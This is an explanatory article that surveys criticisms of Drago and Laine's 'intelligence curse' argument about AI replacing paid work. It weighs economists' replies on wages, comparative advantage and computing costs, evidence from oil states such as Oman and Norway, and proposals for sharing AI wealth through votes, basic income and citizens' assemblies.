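# Criticisms of Luke Drago's "intelligence curse" argument and the replies to them

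## The argument and the premises its critics attack

The intelligence curse is a hypothesis about what would happen to ordinary people once artificial intelligence can do nearly all paid work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who developed it in essays published in 2024 and 2025, argue that states and companies look after people largely because they need the work, revenue and security that people supply. If AI supplied these instead, states and companies would lose much of their reason to build schools, pay salaries or protect free speech. The name adapts the "resource curse", the tendency (disputed among scholars) of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, worse government or lower living standards than comparable countries.

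Economists, forum commenters and people who work on AI safety have attacked nearly every step of this argument, though many were responding to similar claims about AI and jobs rather than to Drago and Laine.

### How the argument developed

According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Drago studied history and politics at Oxford, managed local election campaigns in North Carolina and later led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Laine did safety research, some of it at MATS. The two co-founded Workshop Labs, a company building AI models aligned to individual users, so they had a commercial stake in one of the remedies they recommend. Workshop Labs has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, where both now work.

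Laine wrote first, posting *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* under the name L Rudolf L on 28 December 2024. The essay was titled "Capital, AGI, and human ambition" on his own blog. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Laine used "capital" to mean both money and the things it buys, such as factories, data centres and software. He claimed that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for human labour. An investor who now has to find, judge and win over a gifted researcher could instead run as many copies of an AI researcher as the hardware allows. Most people would lose their leverage over the world, which comes from doing work that somebody needs.

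Readers of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* mostly argued about whether to save money before AGI arrives and how unequal the future will be, rather than about its main point. Scott Alexander's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on Astral Codex Ten, presents the essay as an argument that wealth inequality will be stagnant and permanent. In the essay's comments, Laine conceded that opening with whether money will matter was "probably a confusing and misleading move". He wrote that his main point was that the interests of the powerful would drift away from those of people while power became more entrenched. An objection about savings or inequality can be right without refuting that point.

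In *The Intelligence Curse* (January 2025), Drago named the idea and added the comparison with oil states. Drago and Laine then reworked both essays into a joint series, also titled *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Its seven chapters, published that April, run from layoffs inside companies to a programme of remedies. Drago presented the thesis to a wider public in a TIME opinion piece, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025), and in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

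Drago's January essay now carries a notice that it is out of date, and the April rewrite softened some of its claims. The January version said that rentier states produced abject poverty for all but a few "in most cases", which the rewrite changed to "in many cases". The rewrite also changed the prediction that control of AGI "will be concentrated" to "will likely be concentrated". Critics who quote the January version are therefore sometimes attacking a stronger claim than the one in the rewrite.

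### Why powerful actors invest in people

*The Intelligence Curse* uses "powerful actors" to mean states, companies and bureaucracies that command large resources. It gives two reasons, neither of them kindness, why such actors look after people.

One reason states invest in their people is money. A state can tax only what people produce, which limits how far it can raise tax rates, so the dependable way to get more revenue is to make the population more productive. States therefore provide schools, roads, courts that protect property, and safety nets that let people take risks. Companies behave in much the same way. Silicon Valley firms do their engineers' laundry because engineers are scarce and can leave.

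The other reason is that people can endanger a ruler's hold on power by voting or by making credible threats to the regime. The two reasons reinforce each other, since educated people with incomes and legal rights can make demands more effectively, and governments sometimes give way even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Laine's account of the history is a little broader. The chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* adapted from his essay gives three reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, growing wealth and better technology, and the incentive to have free, prosperous and educated citizens. It expects AI to help a great deal with wealth, have some complicated effect on morals, and remove only the incentive. The argument can therefore hold even if self-interest is not the sole cause of decent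 government, as long as the other causes are too weak to sustain it alone.

A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from its citizens' work, shows what the loss of the incentive might look like. The intelligence curse argument holds that the rulers of such a state spend what it takes to extract and export the oil. The citizens could do plenty of taxable work, but the rulers have little financial reason to train them for it.

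Drago and Laine argue that AGI resembles oil because it takes immense capital to develop, a few labs, states and suppliers will probably control it, and whoever collects the income from it does not need a working population. Earlier technologies differed because they needed users. Drago illustrates this with a company that buys laptops for its analysts. Each analyst gets more done, and the laptops are useless without them. Then in 2030 the company can rent an AI agent that does an analyst's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. The figures are invented, but the example illustrates the difference between a machine that makes a worker more valuable and one that replaces the worker, which is the distinction the argument depends on.

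### The five premises

Drago and Laine do not number the steps of their argument. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. AI will strip most human work of its market value.
2. Income from AI will then replace income from people, for states and for companies.
3. Actors who do not need people will stop investing in them.
4. Votes, goodwill and institutions will not reliably make up for the lost incentive.
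5. Spreading AI widely, with defences against misuse, is a better remedy than centralising it.

Economists object most to the claim about work. Laine asks readers to assume, with little argument, that AI does the vast majority of paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply, and that human labour at those tasks has lost nearly all its market value. But the second assumption does not automatically follow from the first. The standard objection is comparative advantage: even when a rival is better at everything, people can still earn by producing whatever requires them to give up the least other output. Other critics reply that customers will still want human teachers or performers. Drago and Laine allow that manual work may last until robots improve.

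*The Intelligence Curse* offers a test for its premise about income. The curse is taking hold when ordinary states' accounts start to look like those of Norway, where oil brings in about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it brings in 75%. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The test is useful, but it detects only a change in where the money comes from. It would flag Norway, even though the paper regards Norway's treatment of its citizens as a triumph. Two objections apply to this premise. One is that companies need customers, and customers need incomes. The other is that AI developers may have to spend everything on staying ahead of their competitors, which would leave them no rent to collect.

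A separate premise is that the powerful would then stop investing in people. "The Intelligence Curse" argues that parents may well go on preferring a human teacher, but the state will have lost its incentive to fund the school. Critics of this premise point out that some oil states spend heavily on their citizens. They also argue that if AI makes a good life very cheap to provide, a small amount of concern among the powerful could be enough for them to provide it.

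Premise 2 removes only the financial reason for looking after people, and a ruler with a full treasury may still do so out of fear of the public. Drago and Laine reply that AI will let states spot nearly every threat early, that autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless, and that a regime that buys off its people can always go back to repression. They therefore expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to succumb to the intelligence curse, and call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for escaping it.

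The argument therefore depends on premise 4 more than the premise's wording suggests, because in a democracy the vote is the main power people would have left. Some critics think voters will insist on a share of the wealth, and Drago wrote in January that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out. Others think the authors underrate goodwill. One forum commenter argued that most legislators would refuse $400 to kill somebody who neither votes nor pays taxes, even with no risk of punishment. A more pessimistic commenter objected that democracy rests on the economic and military importance of the masses and would not outlast it.

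Premise 5 is a recommendation, and a reader can accept the diagnosis without it. The authors argue that restricting AI to a few actors is the most likely way to bring about the curse, and that institutional reform would not be stable without wide ownership of the technology. *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that spreading powerful AI also gives it to people who would do harm, and proposes "hardening" in response, which means building defences such as disease monitoring and secure software. Critics in AI safety doubt that these defences would be ready in time.

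### An incentive and a forecast

Much of the dispute is about how strongly to read the argument. Drago opened his January essay with a line from the investor Charlie Munger, "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome", which treats incentives and outcomes as nearly the same thing. He also put the chance of AGI within one to twenty years above 90%, and expected society to be locked into the result one to five years after AI that beats people at most economic activity became widely available. The April chapter that replaced the essay contains neither forecast. The reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on them, and a reader could think both far too confident and still worry about the curse.

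The joint series, *The Intelligence Curse*, is more careful in places. Its introduction describes what happens "if we do nothing", but the authors "reject the view that this path is inevitable" and say the series exists to change the incentives. Elsewhere they grant that culture, governments and institutions have great inertia. Still, the chapter that defines the curse has sentences stating flatly that powerful actors "won't invest", which gives critics some reason to read the thesis as a prediction.

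Drago and Laine argue that competition connects the incentive to an outcome. A government may want to be generous but be unable to do so and still keep up with its rivals. *The Intelligence Curse* borrows a model from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which rates possible societies by how well their people live and how well they compete with rival states. Only the sufficiently competitive ones survive. A new technology may make kinder societies possible while making a harsher kind more competitive than any of them, in which case states can become worse places to live even though better ones were available. Bronze is one of the historical cases. Because it was scarce, only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron armed many more men, and power spread out again.

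This history is suggestive, but it supports a claim about the long run better than a claim about any one country or decade. Drago and Laine also consider three ways AI might end the pressure. They agree that abundance would soften it, but argue that neither rivalry nor greed has a natural stopping point. A single dominant power would have no rivals to fear, but its subjects would have no recourse if it became corrupt. New coordination tools might let humanity avoid competitive traps, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace labour before such tools are ready.

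Drago's and Laine's separate essays also differ on how bad the default outcome would be. In Drago's January essay, the default outcome is mass poverty. Laine had written in December that, given sufficiently strong AI, the risk was not one of "insufficient material comfort"; his best case was a richer, more unequal Norway in which nobody without capital could change anything, and his worst was extinction. The joint series includes both views. The objection that AI will make everyone rich is therefore serious against Drago's version but much weaker against Laine's, which is about power and the chance to rise.

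A forum commenter called the scenario of mass unemployment under a few stable AI owners implausible. Laine replied that he was describing "a class of concerns" about the balance of power, not a scenario, and that he expected these concerns to matter in many different futures. The commenter also thought that uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone first. Laine accepted that the curse would never arrive if that happened, but said that somebody should still prepare for the worlds in which the curse does arrive.

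Another commenter argued that economic pressures act too slowly to matter compared with AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Laine agreed that selection among institutions is often slow, but suggested that very fast AI progress could compress much of it into a few calendar years, and that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. He made an exception for the case where AI advances fast enough to put a single actor in control of everything, to which he said different strategies apply.

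## Whether people would still earn a living and matter as customers

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, responded to Laine's December essay within two weeks. His *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) quotes Laine and argues that people would still earn money even if AI could do every task they do now. Economists usually raise this objection when somebody predicts the end of paid work.

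Part of the case is historical. Tabarrok says machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet workers still receive 50 to 60% of GDP, about the same share as two centuries ago. Automation made people richer, so they bought more of whatever still needed labour. It also drew investment into equipment that made the remaining workers more productive, and it created new tasks. Drago responded to this kind of argument in a 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, which The Cognitive Revolution reposted as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. He said earlier machines never encroached on people's main advantage, the ability to think and then act in the world. If he is right, two centuries of steady shares are weak evidence about AGI, because some essential work still needed a human mind throughout.

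### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Tabarrok's other argument is based on comparative advantage. A highly skilled person might outperform everyone on an assembly line, but working there would take time away from teaching at a university, so somebody else does the assembly work. Tabarrok argues that using AIs would involve similar trade-offs because their supply will never be free or infinite.

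Suppose an hour of computing can make 10 reports or 5 meals, and an hour of human work can make 1 report or 2 meals. The computer is better at both, but it gives up two reports for every meal it makes, while a person gives up only half a report. The person should therefore specialise in meals.

Comparative advantage gives the person a role, but the wage depends on how scarce, and therefore how expensive, computing is. If computing costs $1 an hour, a machine-made meal costs $0.20. A person who cooks two meals an hour can then earn at most $0.40 an hour, assuming customers don't care who cooked them. If computing costs $100 an hour, a machine-made meal costs $20, and the same person cooking the same two meals can earn up to $40 an hour.

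A wage of $0.40 an hour is less alarming than it looks, because an hour's pay still buys two machine-made meals. The problem is necessities that do not get cheaper along with computing, such as land to live on, or the energy and farmland that the example leaves out of the price of a meal.

The economics writer Noah Smith saw this problem early and argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that computing will always be scarce relative to the uses people find for it. Even if an AI were five times as good as a human doctor, the doctor might still see the patient, because the same computing would bring in twice as much if used for electrical engineering. He thought cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would think of more valuable uses for it and would happily pay $300 for a haircut.

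But horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, and they were still replaced because the city land and human time needed to keep them became worth more in other uses. Smith thought people would face the same kind of competition over energy. If AI's owners could turn energy into computing without hitting any other limit, they might bid up the price of energy beyond what ordinary people can pay. He expected the cost of chip factories to limit computing first, and expected most governments to step in if it did not.

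When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that he had only called good jobs possible, and that they depend on limits that apply to AI and not to people. He now presents the essay as a case for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. This makes it a much weaker objection to the intelligence curse, because it relies on governments protecting people whose work they may no longer need. Drago and Laine question whether governments would do so.

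In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) also conceded that technology and investment, more than comparative advantage, explain why wages rose as the labour force grew. His new argument was that people and AIs are imperfect substitutes. Perfect substitutes exchange at the same rate in every task, so an AI that replaces ten software engineers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Workers with and without degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other, and AIs and people are surely even less so.

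This is true, but it doesn't guarantee people a living. In the example above, an hour of computing replaces ten people writing reports or two and a half people making meals, and the person may still earn only $0.40. Tabarrok grants that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. He relies on economic growth to prevent this, but says it would not if fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence took many jobs without making the economy much richer.

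### What economic models imply for wages

In reply to the claim that new and better jobs will appear, Drago and Laine cite economists who model AGI directly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), one of their two main sources, divides work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they take. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. At first automation raises wages, because the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Later there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can absorb, so some compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine would earn for the same work. This can happen well before machines can do every task.

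Investment pulls the other way, because more machines make the remaining human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period, and some tasks are always too hard | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Collapse as full automation nears |
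| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Early burst | Machines take many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover and rise with output once investment catches up |

Drago and Laine write that Korinek and Suh's work shows that "by default, wages plummet", although their caption to the chart mentions the recovery. The model doesn't treat any scenario as the default. Wages collapse in the two AGI scenarios because Korinek and Suh assume that machines will be able to do everything people can. The paper therefore supports the claim that wages fall if AI becomes fully general, but offers no evidence that it will.

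The other source is *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) by Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research organisation Epoch AI. Barnett starts from a textbook formula in which output equals A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital and A is the state of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the value of the extra output from one more worker. Drago and Laine take three mechanisms from Barnett's essay.

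The first mechanism is a shortage of capital. If a and b are both one half and AI multiplies the number of workers by a hundred while capital stays the same, the wage falls to a tenth of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to its old level. The second mechanism is a shortage of a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Then a and b add up to less than one, and wages fall even when labour and capital grow together. Better technology can offset this for a while, but Barnett argues that technology must eventually approach physical limits.

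The third is that AIs may cost less to run than people cost to keep alive. In an economy of human workers, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce would shrink until wages rose. If cheaper AIs can replace those workers, wages could stay below that level.

Barnett guessed that human wages had roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He thought rapid innovation could keep wages up for years after AGI, but also wrote that comparative advantage does not rule out wages too low to buy food. He cautioned that his odds concern wages rather than welfare, since people might live well on dividends, state support or charity. Drago and Laine quote the odds without this caveat.

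Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, cites Drago and Laine's series among "world-building exercises" about AGI. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that computing can do all work and that its supply grows without limit. Machines then end up doing everything that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, though people may help. People may keep some less essential work, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, because automating it isn't worth the computing.

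As in the meals example, a worker's wage then cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to do the same job. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop rising with the economy, because the price of computing settles at a constant level, whereas Smith expected its value to rise without limit. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, while all the world's computers might one day perform 10^54.

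The optimistic part of this depends on computing being the only scarce input. Barnett adds land as another, and Korinek and Suh likewise find that a fixed resource such as minerals can cause stagnation and a wage collapse. Even if wages hold up, Restrepo's result exposes a gap in the comparative-advantage objection, because the intelligence curse works through where states and companies get their income. A government whose citizens earn decent wages but produce a thousandth of national income has little financial reason to educate them. Premise 2 could therefore come true even if premise 1 is wrong about the value of work.

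### Human teachers

Another objection is that people will still pay for humans to do some work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for humans, such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is so firm. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

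On teachers, Drago and Laine replied that the state would no longer have a reason to fund schools. *The Intelligence Curse* extends this argument to anything that develops people's ability to work and to "any luxury that relies on their surplus income". The argument is reasonable for state schools if the state's only motive is future tax revenue, but less convincing for services that people can buy themselves. A parent who owns shares in AI companies, or who receives a share of AI wealth from the state, could hire a teacher directly. Billionaires could too, and Tabarrok expects AI's owners to spend heavily on handmade goods and on services that machines have not made cheap.

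People could keep earning a living by selling services to one another only if money kept coming in from outside. The economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss this problem in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). People also buy machine-made goods, so some of their money leaves the human economy, and machines don't buy human services in return. Suppose people spend half their earnings on each other and half on machine-made goods. Each $100 that AI's owners spend on human services then supports $200 of human income ($100, then $50, then $25 and so on). If the owners stop spending, that income shrinks toward zero.

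Demand for human company could support many jobs, but only while the owners of AI keep paying for it. Those jobs look fairly safe if ownership is spread widely among ordinary people, but if it is narrow, a teacher would depend on the tastes of a few rich households, which is close to the dependence that Drago and Laine fear.

### Customers and new bottlenecks

The interviewer Gus Docker asked Drago whom a company like Microsoft would sell to if graduates had no jobs. Drago answered that companies would sell "probably to each other", with governments as further customers. He expected fewer cafés, more data centres and an "increasingly closed loop" of trade.

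Trade between companies only partly answers the objection, because much of it today ultimately supplies consumers. The series adds that production can serve whatever states and owners want. States want control of territory, and an owner might want to colonise Mars or simply to live in pleasure and security. Korinek reaches a similar conclusion in the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which describes an economy that could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Nothing in economics rules out such an economy, so the objection fails if it means that companies cannot prosper without mass consumption.

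The objection has more force as a claim about the differing interests of owners. One reader of Laine's December essay agreed that AI would replace labour and increase inequality, but argued that "capital" would then stop being a useful category. Once anyone with money could buy work, value would move to whatever limited production next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earths. That would greatly benefit the owner of a rare-earth refinery but not the owner of an ice cream truck.

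The reader thought this would divide today's powerful companies. Walmart and Apple sell to the public, Google and Facebook sell advertising aimed at the public, and most of Amazon's revenue comes from retail. All of them would lose business if people had no money, so they might resist the companies that profit only from AI. Someone in the thread pointed out that chip factories and power stations are capital too. This corrects the reader's terminology, but the companies could still divide in the way the reader described.

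Drago and Laine expect something similar. In their account, the café chain and the marketing firm become irrelevant while landlords and energy companies earn more than ever. They expect companies that serve the public to "fizzle out" without much of a fight as their customers lose income. That conclusion seems hasty, because some of those companies are among the largest in the world and could lobby to protect their customers' incomes long before the money ran out. But each of them also saves money by replacing its own staff, and would prefer other employers to keep paying wages.

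Shares and state payments would do more than corporate lobbying to keep people mattering as customers. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but still expect most people to become far richer. They argue that even small holdings of property or pensions would grow enormously, and that governments would support those who own almost nothing. They published this on the site of Mechanize, a company trying to automate all work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Still, they are right that people could lose their wages without losing their purchasing power. A shareholder without a job could still buy things, so companies would still have reason to please her. But she could no longer threaten to stop working, and her income would depend on the law continuing to protect her shares or on voters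 continuing to approve her payments.

### Automation and jobs so far

Drago and Laine predicted that large office-based companies would replace staff from the bottom up, first by hiring fewer juniors and later through layoffs that move up towards management. They call this "pyramid replacement" and acknowledge that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow it. In the 2025 interview, Drago cited a new paper that found falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in fields such as software engineering, though he said he had only skimmed it.

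Some companies have since gone further than a hiring freeze. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reports that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey's company Block was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and that Dorsey gave AI tools as the reason. An employer's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. It also doesn't show what the former staff earn next, whereas premise 1 is about the value of human work across the economy.

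Some wages are rising. Fortune (2026) reported in April that electricians, plumbers and heating technicians were earning large premiums, especially on data-centre sites. Restrepo offers one explanation. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, wages adjust gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If AI's abilities advance in jumps, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn high premiums for a time, while others' wages fall suddenly. According to Fortune, the trades fit the second pattern. They also fit Tabarrok's view that growth raises demand for human work, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right from wage data collected before capable robots arrive.

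The price of computing is more directly relevant to Smith's argument from scarcity. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of using AI for ordinary jobs fell at anything like that rate, the most people could earn for the same work would fall too. Epoch also estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The first range is small compared with the world's workforce, even though AIs don't sleep, so Smith's argument keeps some force. It would have much less if the efficient models were good enough for most jobs.

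## Whether AI wealth would act like oil wealth, and whether voters would share it

If wages collapse while AI makes the economy rich, most people's living standards will depend on whoever collects the income. Drago and Laine look to oil states to predict how the recipients would behave. Forum commenters raised several objections to the comparison, and some of Drago and Laine's own country cases also complicate it.

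### Rents and competition

One commenter on Drago's January essay argued that nobody could live off AI the way a ruler lives off an oilfield. The value of oil in the ground changes little whatever its owner does. But an AI model loses much of its value once a competitor builds a stronger or cheaper one, so its developer must keep spending everything on the next model.

This objection may be right about developers' profits, but the rent could go to somebody else. If AI companies compete their profits away, the suppliers of chips, electricity and land can still charge them heavily, and a state can tax those suppliers without needing a working population. The commenter didn't find the objection reassuring, because a comfortable rentier might leave a neglected citizen's potato field alone, whereas companies in a desperate race might want the land. Laine similarly wrote in another thread that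 if many rival powers all depended on AI, the equilibrium would be to spend everything on competition "and none on human welfare", though he thought it far from certain that the world would get there.

Another commenter suggested that AGI might be an actor with its own goals, not a resource. Drago replied that he was claiming only that AGI creates incentives "quite similar to the resource curse". That reply also helps with the objection about profits, since the incentive depends on where revenue comes from, not how easily it comes. But it needs evidence that sources of revenue shape how states treat people.

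A critic of the joint series doubted that such evidence exists. He rejected the standard story of the resource curse and said that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to prove anything. Drago replied by quoting three scholars. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that countries that depend on the same export develop similar states, unless they had already built a strong state. The historian Frederick Cooper described oil in 2002 as a "spigot economy", which needs little labour and enriches whoever controls the tap. The sociologist Miguel Centeno showed in 1997 how Latin American governments sold commodities instead of learning to tax. By 1900 nitrate and iodine made up 14% of Chile's GDP but half of state revenue.

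These works explain the mechanism far better than a comparison of two countries could. But they are mostly about whether a state learns to tax and govern, not whether its people live well. Peru's guano income even allowed it to abolish a regressive tax. Karl's exception also matters a great deal, because today's rich democracies built their states long before AI.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

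Drago and Laine cite a better-matched pair of countries from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023). Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 a person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Each was desperately poor in the 1970s and then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

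Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolution. Oman's first oil-rich sultan, Said, refused to share the money. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence and 0.8% to education, and he told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". Marxist rebels in the south then set out to take over the whole country, and a second movement began organising in the cities. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. Under Qaboos, the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

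Eibl and Hertog tested whether Oman was a special case by comparing oil states that faced a mass movement seeking national power with oil states that did not. In the 15 years after such a threat appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Neither separatist revolts nor revolts in countries without oil had a consistent effect of this kind.

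This supports Drago and Laine's view that rulers with oil money neglect people by default, but it also shows that fear can replace the missing financial incentive. Drago and Laine doubt that such generosity would last, but Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to persist, because withdrawing one helps opponents mobilise support. A commenter on Drago's essay similarly argued that many failed rentier states were poor or badly organised before they found their resource, and that it is easier not to build a school than to tell a generation that it can no longer attend one.

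That is a good reason to expect a rich country to do better than Congo. But a rallying point is little help to people who cannot organise, so a lot depends on whether AI surveillance and drones would work as well as Drago and Laine expect, and there is no evidence about that from oil states.

The same commenter thought that AI companies might support a relatively small welfare payment to keep society from unravelling. But a small payment could backfire. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. They also find that direct payments to people prevent conflict better than transfers to local governments.

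Norway shares its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit good government, but point out that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. They call this route "narrow and ever-shrinking". They cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) as evidence that established democracies escape the curse.

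That study supports them less firmly than they suggest. Masi and Ricciuti examined 12 developing countries, not including Norway, after the rate of new oil discoveries had peaked. Most became less democratic than similar countries without such discoveries. The established democracies that escaped harm were India and Colombia. Neither relied mainly on natural resources, which brought in only about 2% of India's GDP and 7% of Colombia's in the years before their peaks. Norway gets most of its state revenue from sources other than oil, so all three democracies still needed their people.

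### The dispute over the resource curse

Some scholars doubt that oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo concluded in 2011 that it does not promote dictatorship over the long run, according to Masi and Ricciuti, who also list several studies that disagree. One test is whether countries become more democratic as their oil production declines. According to *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, democracy scores in 36 countries rose about nine percentage points above trend in the 15 years after production peaked.

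Studies may disagree partly because they average over different situations. Houle (2017), in *A two-step theory and test of the oil curse*, finds that oil has contradictory effects on whether an autocracy falls, but makes democracy less likely to follow if one does. *Resource windfalls, political regimes* reports that windfalls have no effect on the political system in democracies but significant effects in autocracies.

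Most cross-country studies link resource wealth to worse health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many of them control for GDP per person, which biases the results against resource-rich countries. If oil raises a poor country's income from $2,000 to $20,000 per person, these studies compare its schools with those of countries that became equally rich without oil, so the country looks bad even if its schools have improved. A few studies avoid this bias and find that resources help human development.

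The curse therefore looks most plausible in autocracies and least plausible in established democracies, where Drago and Laine's warning would be most surprising. They argue that AI would be worse than oil because it could also replace soldiers and officials. That may be true, but the more AI differs from oil, the weaker the history of oil states is as evidence about AI.

### Voters and a basic income

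In his reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that a few people will own the future forever. One is that governments may step in, which he finds "pretty likely". Voters may reject wealth taxes while growth still depends on capitalism, but they could feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A tax that made fortunes grow more slowly than the economy would eventually bring equality. For example, if a fortune grows at 3% a year in an economy growing at 5%, its share of the economy halves about every 36 years.

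Alexander agrees with Laine that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for governments to serve their citizens, though he expects existing democracies to last at least for a while. His optimism also depends on governments staying democratic and stronger than AI companies. He suggests that the White House could ask companies to make their models obey the US government over the company when the two conflict. This would protect the government from the companies, but citizens would still need some other safeguard against the government.

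A pessimistic commenter described how voters could lose their power gradually, with the powerful abandoning one economically useless group at a time while promising everyone else that they were safe. This would be harder if AI replaced most workers at once, because the losers would then be a majority. But Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior employees first and managers later, which would give the powerful time to divide people.

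Drago said that people could vote their way out, but added that "our governments aren't ready". He had helped gather experts' advice on governing AI by 2030, and its economic section asked governments to "consider bold, innovative policy ideas", which he translated as "we have no idea what to do".

There are now many proposals for sharing AI wealth. The best known is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for universal redistribution and separately discuss how a state would fund them. They think redistribution could matter even if many well-paid jobs survive, because the owners of capital may receive a much larger share of income.

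Antoine Vergne thinks elections are too slow to keep up with AI. His essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* responds to Drago and Laine. He likes their remedies but says they overlook citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. His main example is France's climate convention of 2019–20, in which 150 citizens met over seven long weekends and wrote 149 proposals. Vergne says more than 60% of these are now policy. For AI he proposes parallel juries on safety, the economic transition, rights and global resources, with another jury to settle conflicts between them.

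Choosing members by lot makes an assembly harder for lobbyists to capture, and the French case shows that ordinary people can draft detailed policy. But the French assembly needed the government to adopt its proposals. If officials no longer depended on the public, learning faster what the public wants would not force them to act on it.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) takes seriously the danger that AGI could break democratic and egalitarian institutions, but calls it a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Drago and Laine call something close to it the default outcome.

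### Cheap help and goodwill

The powerful might share AI wealth without much persuading. Another commenter on Drago's essay argued that AI would reduce both the benefit and the cost of looking after people, and that nobody knows which would fall faster. If the economy became 100 times larger, 1% of its output would equal everything produced today. A few powerful people who cared a little could then keep everyone comfortable. The commenter compared them to vegans, who care about animals although animals can do nothing for them.

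The comparison with vegans shows that some concern can survive without an incentive, but it offers limited comfort because vegans have not ended factory farming. Laine agreed that "a fairly trivial fraction" of a post-AGI economy might be enough for human prosperity, but he doubted that the arrangement would last. He reads history as showing that people do well only when their welfare is tied to power.

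The commenter who doubted that legislators would kill a useless citizen for $400 pointed to the Covid lockdowns, in which the US accepted large economic losses partly to protect elderly people. Someone replied that people find harm easier to accept at a distance, as when they buy a $5 T-shirt made by a badly paid child abroad. Drago agreed and gave the expanded US child tax credit of 2021 as another example. He said it lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty, and quoted an early study in which the first payments cut food shortages among low-income families with children by 25%. Congress did not renew the expanded credit, and child poverty rose sharply the next year.

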